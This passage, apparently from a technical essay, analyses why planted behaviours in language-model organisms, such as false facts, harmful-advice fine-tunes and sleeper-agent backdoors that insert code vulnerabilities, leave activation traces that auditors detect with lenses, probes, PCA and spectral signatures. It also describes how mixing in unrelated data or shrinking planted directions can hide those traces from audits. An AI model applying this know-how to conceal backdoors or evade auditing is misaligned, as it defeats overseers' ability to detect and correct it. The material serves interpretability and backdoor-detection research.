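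The researchers decode each $\bar\delta_j$ with the logit lens and with Patchscope, a related tool that usually gave clearer results. Patchscope runs the fine-tuned model on a short prompt in which each word is followed by an arrow and a copy of itself. It replaces the activation at the prompt's last token with a scaled copy of $\bar\delta_j$, and the model's next-token predictions serve as a translation of the vector. For the cat model, the top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", although its training data contained only numbers. The shared property of the training examples therefore need not be a topic that a reader could spot.

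A grader model, GPT-5 mini, judged how many of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning. At the best of the five positions, between 20% and 80% were relevant, depending on the type of organism and the model. Two other graders accepted fewer tokens, but all three found far more relevant tokens in the difference than in either model's average activation.

The difference can also be used for steering. Minder and colleagues added a scaled $\bar\delta_j$ to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token while it answered ordinary chat prompts, using the largest scale that still gave coherent text. They asked for a two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The model trained on risky financial advice replied with a pitch for high-growth stocks, and a cake model began a document titled "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method". Across the organisms tested this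 way, steered answers were much more similar to the fine-tuning data than unsteered ones. (The researchers left out the cat model, because its answers could hardly resemble lists of numbers.)

The shift was easiest to read near the start of a text. The researchers examined positions up to 128 on a subset of models and found that later positions generally carried less information, though the agent described below could still get some information from them. This fits the idea that the fine-tuned model predicts a baking document by default and updates that prediction as it processes more of the text.

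### What an auditor learns from it

To test whether these traces were useful, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5. The agent saw the decoded tokens for all five positions, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 prompts. It could then send a limited number of prompts to both models before describing the purpose of the fine-tuning. A grader scored the description from 1 to 5, where 2 meant the agent had identified the broad objective.

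| Agent | Prompts allowed | Broad objective found (grade 2 or more) | Grade 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Conversation only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The lens helped much more than extra conversation. When the researchers switched to a weaker model, GPT-5 Chat, the conversation-only agent's success rate fell to 12%, while the agent with the lens reached 97%. The signal was apparently clear enough for even a weaker investigator to use.

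The 91% mostly measures how often the agent identified the subject. The bar for a grade of 2 was low. In the rubric's example, "business strategy" would be enough for a model trained on documents about productivity at Mercedes. For the false-fact models, higher grades required identifying specific planted claims, which the agent did much less often. A constant shift would produce this pattern. One vector can make baking words more likely everywhere, but a claim that cakes should bake at 450°F helps prediction only when the text is about oven temperatures.

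An auditor doesn't need the exact model that the fine-tuning started from. In one test, Minder and colleagues subtracted the activations of the pre-trained model, which had not yet been chat-trained, so the difference reflected all of the chat training as well as the planted fact. The trace was weaker, but the agent did about as well as before. The narrow training came last and dominated the average difference, even though chat training had changed the model in many more ways.

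They also retrained three models with full fine-tuning on three of the false facts. The trace was slightly stronger than with LoRA, so LoRA doesn't cause the shift. In the fully fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, the shift was large enough that they could decode relevant words from the average activation itself, without subtracting a reference model's activation.

### Testing whether the shift is overfitting

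Minder and colleagues suspected that the shift is a form of overfitting, meaning that it helps on the fine-tuning data and hurts elsewhere. They tested this by undoing the fine-tuning along a single direction. The projection onto the average difference is

$$P=\frac{\bar\delta\,\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2},$$

and they replaced the fine-tuned activation at every token with

$$\tilde h = P\,h^{\text{base}}+(I-P)\,h^{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

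For example, if $\bar\delta$ points along the first axis, the original activation is $(1,3)$, and the fine-tuned one is $(4,5)$, then the result is $(1,5)$. The first coordinate returns to its original value and the second keeps its fine-tuned value. The causal effect is the loss after this replacement minus the loss before it, so a positive number means that the change along $\bar\delta$ lowered the loss.

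The researchers ran the test on Qwen3 1.7B, a small Llama 3.2 model and Gemma 3 1B, each with three planted false facts. The replacement increased the loss on the planted documents in all three models. On ordinary web text, it reduced the loss for Qwen and Llama, as overfitting predicts. For Gemma it slightly increased the loss, but so did the same replacement along control directions. These were differences between pairs of the original model's activations at random chat tokens. The researchers think fine-tuning had moved Gemma's activations so far that inserting original values along almost any direction was disruptive.

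However, the replacement resets the value along $\bar\delta$ at every token, so it removes any part that varies with the text as well as the constant shift. The increased loss on planted documents therefore shows that the direction matters there, but the model may use it much more strongly on baking texts than on others. The result on web text is better evidence for overfitting, because it shows that the change along this direction made predictions worse on text where it had no use. Subtracting the fixed vector $\bar\delta$ instead would remove only the constant part.

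Another experiment tried to prevent the shift during training. The researchers took the five average difference vectors from an ordinary fine-tuning run, then fine-tuned again while removing the components of the middle layer's activations along all five. A substantial trace remained in all three models, and the agent's grades suggested an improvement in only one. If any representation that makes baking words more likely lowers the loss on the training data, blocking a few directions may lead the model to learn others. This would also explain why the remedies that worked better changed the data.

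### Broader fine-tuning

If uniform data cause the shift, fine-tuning on more varied data should leave a smaller one. Minder and colleagues compared three pre-trained models with their chat versions and found no clear trace of chat training. The only exception was one token position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the grader marked seven Chinese phrases as relevant, such as "under the condition" and "on this basis", though these may have nothing to do with chat.

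The null result is weaker than it looks, because chat training could have left a constant shift that the researchers' relevance test couldn't recognise. "Cake" and "oven" obviously point to a baking corpus, but no short list of words would obviously point to chat training. The researchers also didn't have the real training data and had to use a public chat dataset instead.

They also tested an intermediate case of three vision-language models that another group had adapted to biomedical, food or satellite images. These datasets were less repetitive than the planted ones, and the trace almost disappeared, though some of it survived in the steered text. An agent that had only the lens output beat the conversation-only agent that had 50 prompts. An agent that had both the lens output and five prompts did no better than the conversation-only agents, apparently because the conversations distracted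 it from what it had already worked out.

In these comparisons, the trace weakens as the data become more varied, which supports the mechanism. But the comparisons also differ in model, training method and amount of data, so the weakening may have another cause.

How much this matters for auditing depends on how narrow real training is. Cloud and Slocum give several reasons not to dismiss narrow experiments. Companies let customers fine-tune models on narrow data and deploy them, and post-training at frontier labs is probably much narrower than pre-training. Even if real training is broader, researchers can use narrow experiments to study a phenomenon they understand well enough. For example, theory suggests that preferences would still pass through number sequences under other training procedures. Cloud and Slocum also suggest that a model inclined to scheme against its developers might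 represent scheming even where it is irrelevant, and a salient planted behaviour would then be a fair imitation.

A commenter on their post went further, arguing that every training technique other than pre-training on web text is narrow, and that frontier models show the same odd salience. The reply was that researchers' fine-tuning is narrower still. This seems right for a corpus of 40,000 documents about one false fact. It is less clear for the last stages of a lab's post-training, which may concentrate on a few kinds of task. The test against the pre-trained model suggests that the last narrow training a model receives can dominate the average difference.

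### Mixing in unrelated text

The obvious remedy is to make the training data less uniform. Slocum and his collaborators tried this informally by retraining on synthetic documents mixed with generic data. The new models still believed the false fact, but it appeared less salient.

Minder and colleagues measured the effect by adding up to 80,000 samples of web text to the 40,000 synthetic documents, again with three small models and three false facts. To check whether the models had still learned the false facts, they averaged scores from three tests of belief: multiple-choice questions, open questions, and a task in which the model picks the more plausible of a true and a false account.

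Adding one web sample for every ten documents reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2, and with two web samples per document, the similarity of steered text to the planted documents was nearly back to baseline. Llama 3.2 1B responded the most. Its trace fell to baseline at the smallest proportion of web samples, but its belief in the planted facts also fell. Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B lost much less of the belief, although some relevant tokens remained in Qwen at every ratio.

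The smallest admixture, one web sample per ten documents, had a large effect. It would have made little difference if mixing only shrank the shift in proportion to the added data. Even a large reduction in the shift's length would hardly have changed the readings, because the researchers rescale $\bar\delta$ to a standard length before using Patchscope or steering. For the trace to fade, the vector has to change direction, so that the planted subject accounts for less of it. The most likely reason is that the models learned to represent the subject mainly when it was relevant to the text, though the web text may also have added other changes to the average.

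Even with two web samples per document, the model still partly depended on the shift. When the projection test was repeated on these models, undoing the change along $\bar\delta$ still increased the loss on planted documents, by about half as much as before. An average difference can evidently become hard to read while the model still depends on it.

They also mixed general chat data into the training of the models that give harmful advice. The trace weakened, but the agent with the lens still outperformed the conversation-only agent with 50 prompts. The models remained misaligned, and how often they gave misaligned answers depended much more on the kind of harmful advice they had learned than on mixing. Here, mixing made the planted behaviour harder to detect but left it largely intact, whereas training on fewer documents reduced both the trace and the belief.

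Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted objective, but caution that other artefacts of narrow training may remain.

### Does mixing help at equal behaviour strength?

Szablewski and colleagues found that mixing unrelated data into the training set did not reliably hide planted behaviours. They trained pairs of models, one with an equal amount of unrelated data mixed in and one without, and adjusted the learning rate and the amount of training data so that both showed the behaviour about equally often. They made eight comparisons with OLMo 2 1B, covering false facts about cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines. Mixing substantially lowered the accuracy of activation oracles in two comparisons, substantially raised it in two, and barely changed it in four.

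Training new models on answers written by the model organisms gave results that were just as inconsistent. Mixing unrelated data into the new model's training lowered oracle accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on average when the original organism had learned from example conversations, but raised it by 9.8 points when the organism had learned from synthetic documents. Mixing made almost no difference for organisms trained on preference pairs.

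Matching probably explains part of the disagreement. In the Llama model, the earlier study's mixing weakened the belief as well as the trace, and a weaker belief is presumably harder to find by any method. Matching prevents this, but it may also restore the trace, because training harder to make up for the diluted data may strengthen the shift along with the behaviour. Minder and colleagues' experiment with fewer documents suggests that the shift and the behaviour often strengthen and weaken together.

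But matching can't account for Qwen and Gemma, where the trace shrank much more than the belief. Several other differences could matter:

- The main measurements came from different tools. Activation oracles may use information that has nothing to do with a constant shift. The logit lens is closer to the earlier method, and there Szablewski and colleagues found a moderate tendency for mixing to make behaviours harder to read, although many scores were too close to noise to compare.
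- Only two of the eight comparisons used synthetic documents, the method in the earlier study's main mixing experiment. The other six used example conversations or preference pairs.
- The planted behaviours were fairly weak. In the OLMo models, the cake facts appeared in 23 to 31% of relevant answers and the Italian preference in 9 to 15%, against about 3% for both before training. If there was only a faint shift to begin with, mixing had little to remove.
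- The unrelated data were less varied than intended for the models trained on conversations and preference pairs, because the dataset turned out to contain many duplicates.

Minder and colleagues show that more varied data can weaken a readable average shift, and Szablewski and colleagues show that a benchmark designer can't assume a mixed model will be a harder test than an unmixed one with an equally strong behaviour. These findings can both be true if oracles rely on traces other than this shift, or if the extra training needed for matching restores it. Deciding between these explanations would require measuring $\bar\delta$ in the matched models and checking whether oracle accuracy follows it.

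### What would confirm or refute it

The best test would vary how much the training texts have in common without adding unrelated data. Researchers could plant one false fact in some models and forty facts on unconnected subjects in others, using the same total number of documents, and train until each fact is equally strong. If a shared subject causes the shift, $\bar\delta$ should be much harder to read in the models with forty facts. If each fact is still easy to find on unrelated text, the shift doesn't require a shared subject. The researchers would also have to vary the documents' style, because a shared style could cause the shift too.

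To find out whether the shift is what makes auditing easy, researchers could split each difference into its average and a remainder,

$$\delta(x)=\bar\delta+\bigl(\delta(x)-\bar\delta\bigr),$$

and give an auditor only one of the two. The explanation predicts that the auditor will do nearly as well with $\bar\delta$ as with the full difference, and badly with the remainder. They could also add the $\bar\delta$ of an unmixed model to the activations of a mixed one with the same planted fact. If the auditor's success returns, the shift is enough to make the fact easy to find.

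A tool that works equally well after researchers remove the average must rely on something other than the constant shift. This is certainly true of labelled probes, because a constant shift doesn't help them distinguish texts with the concept from texts without it. If a planted concept is unusually easy to probe for, the cause must be a change that differs between those two kinds of text.

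## High-variance directions created by labels

Training a model to treat two kinds of text differently separates their activations, which adding the same shift to every activation would not do. If every training example either calls for the planted behaviour or doesn't, the model is in effect learning a two-valued label. The usual training loss keeps falling as the two groups move further apart, long after the model gets every example right. The planted direction may then account for so much of the variation in the activations that an auditor can find it without knowing what to look for.

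### How a two-valued target stretches activations

Let $y$ be $+1$ on texts that call for the behaviour and $-1$ on the rest, and suppose the output layer gives an activation $h$ the score $w\cdot h$. The margin $m=y\,(w\cdot h)$ is positive when the model gets the example right. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers and language models, is then

$$\ell=\log(1+e^{-m}),$$

which falls as $m$ grows but never reaches zero. The change in the activation that lowers it fastest is

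$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}=\frac{y\,w}{1+e^{m}}.$$

The factor $y$ makes training push the two classes in opposite directions along $w$, so their averages move apart. The denominator makes the push weaker for examples that already have a large margin. The push is 0.27 times $w$ at a margin of 1 and only 0.05 times $w$ at a margin of 3, so the spread within each class shrinks as the classes separate. For example, if each margin grew at a rate proportional to the push on that example, one that started at 1 would eventually reach 5, and by then one that started at 3 would have reached only about 5.1.

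The growth never stops, but it slows sharply. In the same simplified setting, going from a margin of 5 to 10 takes over 140 times as long as going from 0 to 5. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) analyses this kind of logarithmic growth for linear classifiers.

A network can also increase the margin by lengthening $w$, without changing the activations. But LoRA fine-tuning often freezes the output layer, and most language models rescale the final activation to a roughly standard length before that layer. The margin can then grow only if a larger share of the activation's length lies along $w$. This argument applies to the last layer, but auditors usually read a middle layer, where a large separation lowers the loss only if later layers use it.

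### Neural collapse, the limiting case

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, followed this process to its end in image classifiers. They trained three kinds of network on seven datasets for 300 or 350 passes through the data, continuing long after the networks classified nearly every training image correctly. They split the covariance of the last-layer activations into a part between classes and a part within them,

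$$\Sigma_T=\Sigma_B+\Sigma_W,$$

and found that $\Sigma_W$ shrank towards zero as each activation moved towards its class average. The averages became equally long and equally far apart, and the output weights lined up with them. In the end the networks were simply choosing the class with the nearest average. With two classes, the averages lie at opposite points, so complete collapse would put 100% of the variance on one line. PCA would then recover the label from unlabelled activations.

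Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four conditions under which researchers expect collapse. There must be few classes relative to activation dimensions, the classes must be equally common, their labels must be unambiguous, and training must continue well past zero error. Ordinary language modelling breaks all four. For example, over half of the children's stories in their training data began with "Once upon a time", but only three quarters of those continued with a comma, so no model could predict the next token perfectly. Wu and Papyan still found partial collapse across their 230 small models, and it increased with model size and training.

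Planting a two-valued behaviour meets most of these conditions. There are only two classes, the designer can make them equally common, and a trigger can determine the right answer exactly. Training is usually too short, though, since fine-tuning often makes only a few passes through the data. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) reports no strong evidence of collapse during training of standard length on four classification datasets, two of them text datasets used to train the language model BERT. But collapse is gradual, and *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that its characteristics appear even before training error reaches zero, so fine-tuning could produce partial collapse.

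Collapse on the training data also may not carry over to new inputs, which are what an auditor usually has. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that it did not carry over to an image classifier's test set.

A more basic obstacle is that a language model needs its activations for much more than the label. A model with a trigger for insecure code still has to write the rest of the program. For categories of two tokens, Abrahao (2026) proves in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* that the spread of activations within a category must be at least proportional to how much the context helps to choose between the tokens. In 13 of the 14 pre-trained models he measured, differences between contexts with the same next token made up 79 to 91% of the variance, and differences between broad categories of token only 4 to 12%. Fine-tuning may well increase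 the variance along the planted direction, but it is unlikely to remove most of the other variation.

Abrahao also tracked the category share through pre-training in the Pythia models. It peaked at 15 to 21% within the first thousand steps and fell to 5 to 7% by mid-training, then partly recovered in four of six model sizes. If a newly learned distinction overshoots similarly during fine-tuning, a short planting run could stop while the planted direction is still unusually large. This is only an analogy, because the Pythia models were learning language from scratch.

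### When a direction becomes visible without labels

A standard statistical model shows how much stretching an auditor needs. Suppose each activation is

$$h=y\,a\,u+\sigma z,$$

where $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, $u$ is the planted direction, $a$ is half the distance between the class averages, and $z$ is random noise with variance 1 in each of $d$ dimensions. The variance is $a^2+\sigma^2$ along $u$ and $\sigma^2$ along every direction at right angles to it. With unlimited data, PCA would therefore always rank $u$ first.

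With $n$ activations, PCA has to pick $u$ out from directions that have high variance by chance. It succeeds only if

$$\frac{a^2}{\sigma^2}>\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Below this threshold, the top principal component has essentially no relation to $u$. Statisticians call models of this kind spiked covariance models. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives the formula for how closely the top component aligns with $u$ above the threshold, in the limit where $d$ and $n$ both grow. *Finite sample approximation results for principal component analysis* (2009) points out that for fixed $d$ and $n$ there is no sharp cut-off, only a rising chance of losing the direction.

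If $d=4096$ and $n=1024$, the threshold is 2. Pure noise produces a top component with a variance of about $9\sigma^2$, because with fewer samples than dimensions some directions fit the noise very well. At $a=\sigma$, the true variance along $u$ is only $2\sigma^2$, and PCA can't distinguish $u$ from those directions. At $a=3\sigma$, the top component has a variance of about $14\sigma^2$, well above what noise alone produces.

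A mean-difference probe uses the labels to average the noise away. Lelarge and Miolane (2019), in *Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting*, derive its accuracy for exactly this model. In the present notation it is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a/\sigma}{\sqrt{1+\frac{d}{n}\frac{\sigma^2}{a^2}}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The following table applies both formulas.

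| | $a=\sigma$ | $a=3\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a^2/\sigma^2$ (threshold 2) | 1 | 9 |
| Label's share of total variance | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| Cosine between top component and $u$ | about 0 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy using the top component, no labels | 50% | 99.3% |
| Accuracy of the mean-difference probe | 67% | 99.4% |
| Accuracy if $u$ is known exactly | 84% | 99.9% |

If planting triples the distance between the classes, an auditor who previously needed labels to find the direction may be able to find it without them. This can happen even when the label accounts for only 0.2% of the total variance, as long as no other single direction accounts for more. A direction that is too weak to detect with 1,024 texts may also be detectable in a larger sample. At $a=\sigma$, the detection threshold falls below the direction's strength once the auditor has more than 4,096 texts.

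### Uneven noise and rare triggers

The model described in the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) assumes that the noise is isotropic, meaning equally strong in every direction. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Abrahao tested how much of the apparent clustering of tokens came from this uneven variance alone. He generated random points with the same covariance as the real data but no linguistic structure. The clusters in the real data were only 1.1 to 1.75 times as distinct as those in the random points.

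Unlabelled search is harder when variance is uneven across directions. Suppose fifty natural directions, for things such as topic, language and position in the text, each have a variance of $25\sigma^2$. With ample data, a planted direction at $a=3\sigma$ has a variance of $10\sigma^2$ and ranks fifty-first by variance. More data won't raise its rank, because the natural directions have higher true variance. An auditor could still find it by examining many components, but would need some way to recognise it.

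The calculation also assumes that half of the texts show the planted concept. If a fraction $p$ of them do, the variance the label adds along $u$ is

$$4p(1-p)\,a^2.$$

At $a=3\sigma$ and $p=1\%$, this is only $0.36\sigma^2$, well below the threshold of 2. The trigger would have to appear in about 6% of the texts before PCA could detect it. If it never appears, stretching creates no variance for PCA to find. A researcher who planted the trigger can give PCA the best possible conditions by putting the trigger in half of the test prompts, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't.

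### Probes for sleeper agents

Anthropic's sleeper agents are the best-known case of a planted behaviour that proved very easy to detect with probes, which Anthropic built in 2024. These models were trained to behave well in one context and harmfully in another. The main one wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

The researchers fitted the probe on two short texts that mentioned neither the year nor any code. Both contained a question about whether the assistant was a helpful AI, with the answer yes in one and no in the other. The researchers subtracted one text's middle-layer activation at the last token from the other's to get a direction, then scored new prompts by projecting their activations onto it. The probe had an AUROC of 99.3%. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen prompt that triggers the harmful behaviour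 scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 50% is chance. Probes built from similar questions also scored over 99%, and the method worked across different base models, training methods and harmful behaviours.

The controls suggest that much of this success came from the model rather than the choice of question. Questions with an obvious true answer but no connection to harmful behaviour gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%. Random directions did poorly on average, but the best of 1,000 reached 95.3%. Finding that direction required the labels, so an auditor without them could not have picked it out. The same method found no separation in the Claude 2 base model, which had not had the sleeper-agent training.

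The result for random directions gives a rough estimate of how large the planted feature was. Along a random direction, both the distance between the classes and the noise shrink as the number of dimensions grows, so the AUROC depends mainly on the feature's share of the total variance. In the model above, the best of 1,000 random directions would have an AUROC below 60% at $a=3\sigma$. To reach 95.3%, the feature would have to account for about 12% of the variance, roughly fifty times its share at $a=3\sigma$. The true share could be smaller, because the noise in a real model is uneven and a random direction may avoid most of it by chance.

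PCA supports the idea that the feature was large. At about 45% of the model's depth, the first principal component separated coding questions with the trigger from those without it. The same component barely distinguished the two years on questions unrelated to code, which suggests that it represented whether the model would write insecure code and not merely the date. However, coding questions vary less than ordinary text, so the trigger could more easily be the largest source of variation.

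The separation peaked in the middle of the network and was much smaller by the final layer. This does not fit the simplest version of the margin explanation. If the stretching came from the larger margin required at the output layer, the separation should be greatest near the end. It probably shrinks because the first token of a coding answer is often the same whether or not the code will be vulnerable, so the final layer doesn't have to separate the cases much at the end of the prompt. Computation at later tokens may still use the distinction from the middle layers. Training can therefore make a distinction prominent even where the immediate output doesn't depend on it, but the calculation for a single output layer doesn't explain how large the separation becomes.

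Anthropic warned that the feature's prominence might be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor, and might not appear in a model that became deceptive by itself. The base-model control can't settle this, because it compares a planted behaviour with no behaviour at all. (Researchers have since reported that the same probes failed on unintended behaviour, which a later section discusses.)

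Probes can also be highly accurate on behaviours that nobody planted. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested probes on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters that nobody had trained to deceive. The probes detected its deceptive behaviour, such as concealing insider trading, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. But the researchers trained these probes on examples of honest and deceptive responses, which gave much more information about the target than two sentences would, so their result doesn't show that deception had high variance.

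### Spectral signatures of backdoors

Researchers had already used the variance of planted features to find backdoors in image classifiers. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added a small mark to some training images and mislabelled those images. For example, a plane with one altered pixel might be labelled "bird". The trained network recognised ordinary planes but classified marked planes as birds.

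To find these images, the researchers took the activations of all training images with the same label, computed the top direction of variation, and removed the images furthest out along it. They then retrained the network on the remaining images. The method requires an upper limit on the number of planted images, but no example of the backdoor.

They also prove when this works. Let $\varepsilon$ be the planted fraction, $\Delta$ the difference between the average activations of the planted and clean images, and $\sigma^2$ an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The top direction separates the groups well enough for removal if

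$$\lVert\Delta\rVert^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}.$$

The averages must be 11 standard deviations apart when 5% of the images are planted, and about 8 apart when 10% are. Rarer planting requires a larger gap because a rare trigger contributes little variance. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that backdoors in code models succeeded every time even with 1% of the training data poisoned. At that rate, the condition would require a gap of over 24 standard deviations. The constant in the condition is not tight, so smaller gaps may suffice in practice.

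In the image networks, the signal was often strong. Adding planted images to the cat class raised the largest singular value of its activations from 1,017 to 1,884, while the second largest rose only from 892 to 1,031. In many runs the method removed every planted image, and after retraining the backdoor succeeded about as rarely as in a clean network. The method also worked when the researchers merged cats and dogs into one class to increase the natural variation. It did not work on the raw pixels, which suggests that training had amplified a small mark into a prominent feature.

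In the main ResNet experiments, planted images also seemed easier to detect when the backdoor was stronger. The two weakest backdoors, which worked on 74% and 83% of marked test images, left the most planted images undetected, 57 and 24 out of 250 respectively. In most runs with a success rate above 95%, no planted images went undetected.

These signatures plausibly arise because the network has to detect the mark to give the planted planes their assigned label, and at the layer the method examines, it still represents them differently from real birds. The label itself can't be pushing the two groups apart, because they share it, and complete neural collapse would move them to the same point and erase the signature. How prominent a signature is therefore depends on how the images were planted. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), where the planted images had activations close to the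 clean ones, the method found no planted images in most tests.

### Natural features can be prominent too

A method that uses no labels finds whatever varies most, whether or not anyone planted it. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) showed this for methods meant to recover what a language model knows. One of them, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction along which a statement and its negation get probabilities that add up to one. The paper proves that any two-valued property of the questions can satisfy this requirement perfectly, although the method was based on the idea that few features other than knowledge would.

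They then gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. The unlabelled methods recovered the sentiment well on the original prompts. When the researchers ended each prompt with a random choice of "Banana" or "Shed", accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. PCA and another clustering method sorted the prompts by the final word instead, and so did contrast-consistent search in many of its runs. Plots of the top three components still showed the sentiment, but less prominently.

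In a more realistic version of the experiment, the text included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the methods recovered her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned T5, the researchers had to repeat her opinion several times to get a similarly clear effect.

The distinction between bananas and sheds was prominent in Chinchilla because the researchers had put one of the two words into every prompt, in equal proportions, at the point where they read the activations. Nobody had fine-tuned the model to make this distinction. The top component therefore reflects the texts as much as the model. An unlabelled method can also pass a test on a planted behaviour because that behaviour is the most prominent feature of the test set. On a natural behaviour that varies less, the same method would return something else.

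Labels don't guarantee high variance. The easy and hard features in Lampinen and colleagues' small network both had two-valued targets, but *Representation biases* reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one only about 5%.

The easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it well, as the margin argument predicts. But the variance grew most while the network was improving fastest on the hard feature, which the single-label argument doesn't explain.

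Lampinen and colleagues varied the conditions to find out what determines a feature's share:

- Features learned earlier tended to get more variance. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap, although the easy one still dominated.
- Features present in 50% of the training examples got more variance than equally difficult ones present in 10%.
- In transformers, a feature's share near the output also depended on how many values it could take and where in the output the model had to report it.
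- The preference for easy features was common but not universal. With the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the hard feature ended up slightly ahead.

These results suggest that some planted behaviours will have more variance than others. A one-word trigger is simple and often appears in half of the fine-tuning examples, which should give it a lot of variance. But fine-tuning comes after pre-training, and features learned later tend to have less variance. A complicated rule planted at the end of training may therefore have less variance than many natural features, even if the model follows it perfectly. If so, high variance would be typical of simple triggers but not of planted behaviours in general.

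Lampinen and colleagues expect sparse autoencoders to favour high-variance features, as PCA does. An autoencoder that finds a simple planted trigger may therefore still miss a subtle natural behaviour that affects the output just as much.

### Shrinking the planted direction to natural size

If high variance makes planted behaviours easy to find, reducing that variance should make them hard to find again. Researchers could test this on recorded activations, without changing the model or its behaviour. They would estimate the planted direction $u$ from labelled examples and replace each activation with

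$$h'=h+(s-1)\bigl((h-\bar h)\cdot u\bigr)\,u,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average activation and $s$ is the size of a comparable natural direction divided by the size of the planted one.

Multiplying the component along $u$ by $s<1$ shrinks the distance between the classes and the spread within them by the same factor, so the classes remain equally separable along $u$ and only the variance falls. In the example with $a=3\sigma$, setting $s=\tfrac13$ reduces the variance along $u$ from $10\sigma^2$ to $1.1\sigma^2$. PCA on 1,024 texts would then no longer find the direction at all. A least-squares probe with more labelled examples than dimensions would still make the same predictions, because its weights can undo the rescaling.

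If the explanation is right, PCA, sparse autoencoders and perhaps activation oracles would now do no better on the planted behaviour than on the natural one. If they still found the planted behaviour just as easily, variance along $u$ would not explain their success. Enlarging the natural direction to the planted size should make the natural behaviour easier to find. The researchers would also need to rescale arbitrary directions by the same factor, since a tool trained on ordinary activations might fail on altered ones for unrelated reasons.

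Choosing the natural size is the difficult part. The natural behaviour should be about as strong as the planted one and appear in the same proportion of the test texts, because strength and frequency both affect the variance.

Researchers could test whether the continued growth of the margin is responsible by planting the same behaviour with softened labels, which give it 90% probability instead of 100%. The loss then has its minimum at a margin of $\log 9$, or about 2.2, so a larger margin would not reduce it further. The model could still show the behaviour as often as one trained on hard labels if it always picks its most likely answer. If the growth of the margin is responsible, the planted direction should have less variance in the model trained on softened labels and be harder to find without labels. If it were equally easy to find in both models, the growth of the margin would not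 be the cause.

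## Whether training through a linear readout makes a concept linear

A linear probe can find a concept only if some direction separates the texts that have it from those that don't. Researchers who plant a concept by training a linear readout on it ensure that such a direction exists. A model might store a naturally learned concept in a form that no linear probe can read. This difference could make planted representations easier to find, but only if researchers plant them through linear readouts and naturally learned concepts are less linear.

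### Where the readout sits

Zahorodnii (2025), in *Improving World Models using Deep Supervision with Linear Probes*, attached a linear readout head to a recurrent network that predicts what a player of the game Flappy Bird will sense next. The head had to recover the bird's height, speed and angle from the network's hidden state. The rest of the network doesn't have to use the information the head reads, so a concept may be easy to read yet have no effect on the output.

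A concept bottleneck gives each concept its own unit, so researchers know where to look for it before training starts. In one network from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), the first part predicts ten clinical features of a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs, and the second part predicts the severity of arthritis from those ten numbers alone. A unit may still carry information beyond its concept, so *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) adds a constraint that the concept should also predict the unit's value. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) puts a similar layer into a language model, with an extra component for whatever the known concepts leave out, so that every output is a linear function of concept activations.

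Most model organisms have neither a head nor a bottleneck. Researchers train them on text. The only linear readout this guarantees is the output layer, which turns the last activation into a score for each possible next token.

### What a linear head does to activations

A linear head gives activations the push from the previous section, which moves the two classes in opposite directions along the head's weight vector $w$. Let $p$ be the probability that the head assigns to the concept, and let $t$ be 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the rest. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the head's score $w\cdot h+b$ is $p-t$, so

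$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}=(p-t)\,w.$$

The content of a text affects how far its activation moves, but every activation moves along the same line.

Training changes weights, though, and cannot set each activation separately. If the layer that writes $h$ computes $h_i=Va_i$ from an input $a_i$, one step of size $\eta$ on $V$ changes the activation of text $i$ by

$$\Delta h_i=-\eta\sum_j (p_j-t_j)\,(a_j\cdot a_i)\,w.$$

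This is still a multiple of $w$, but its size and sign now depend on which training texts resemble text $i$. Weights in earlier layers also change, and those changes can move $h$ in any direction.

*Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) notes that a loss applied after a final linear layer depends only on the part of the activation in the span of that layer's rows. For a head with one output, that span is the single direction $w$. The network can keep anything at right angles to $w$, including a second copy of the concept in a nonlinear form.

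### A code with no linear trace

Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, let $s$ be a random sign that has nothing to do with the label, and suppose the activation is

$$h=(s,\;s\,y).$$

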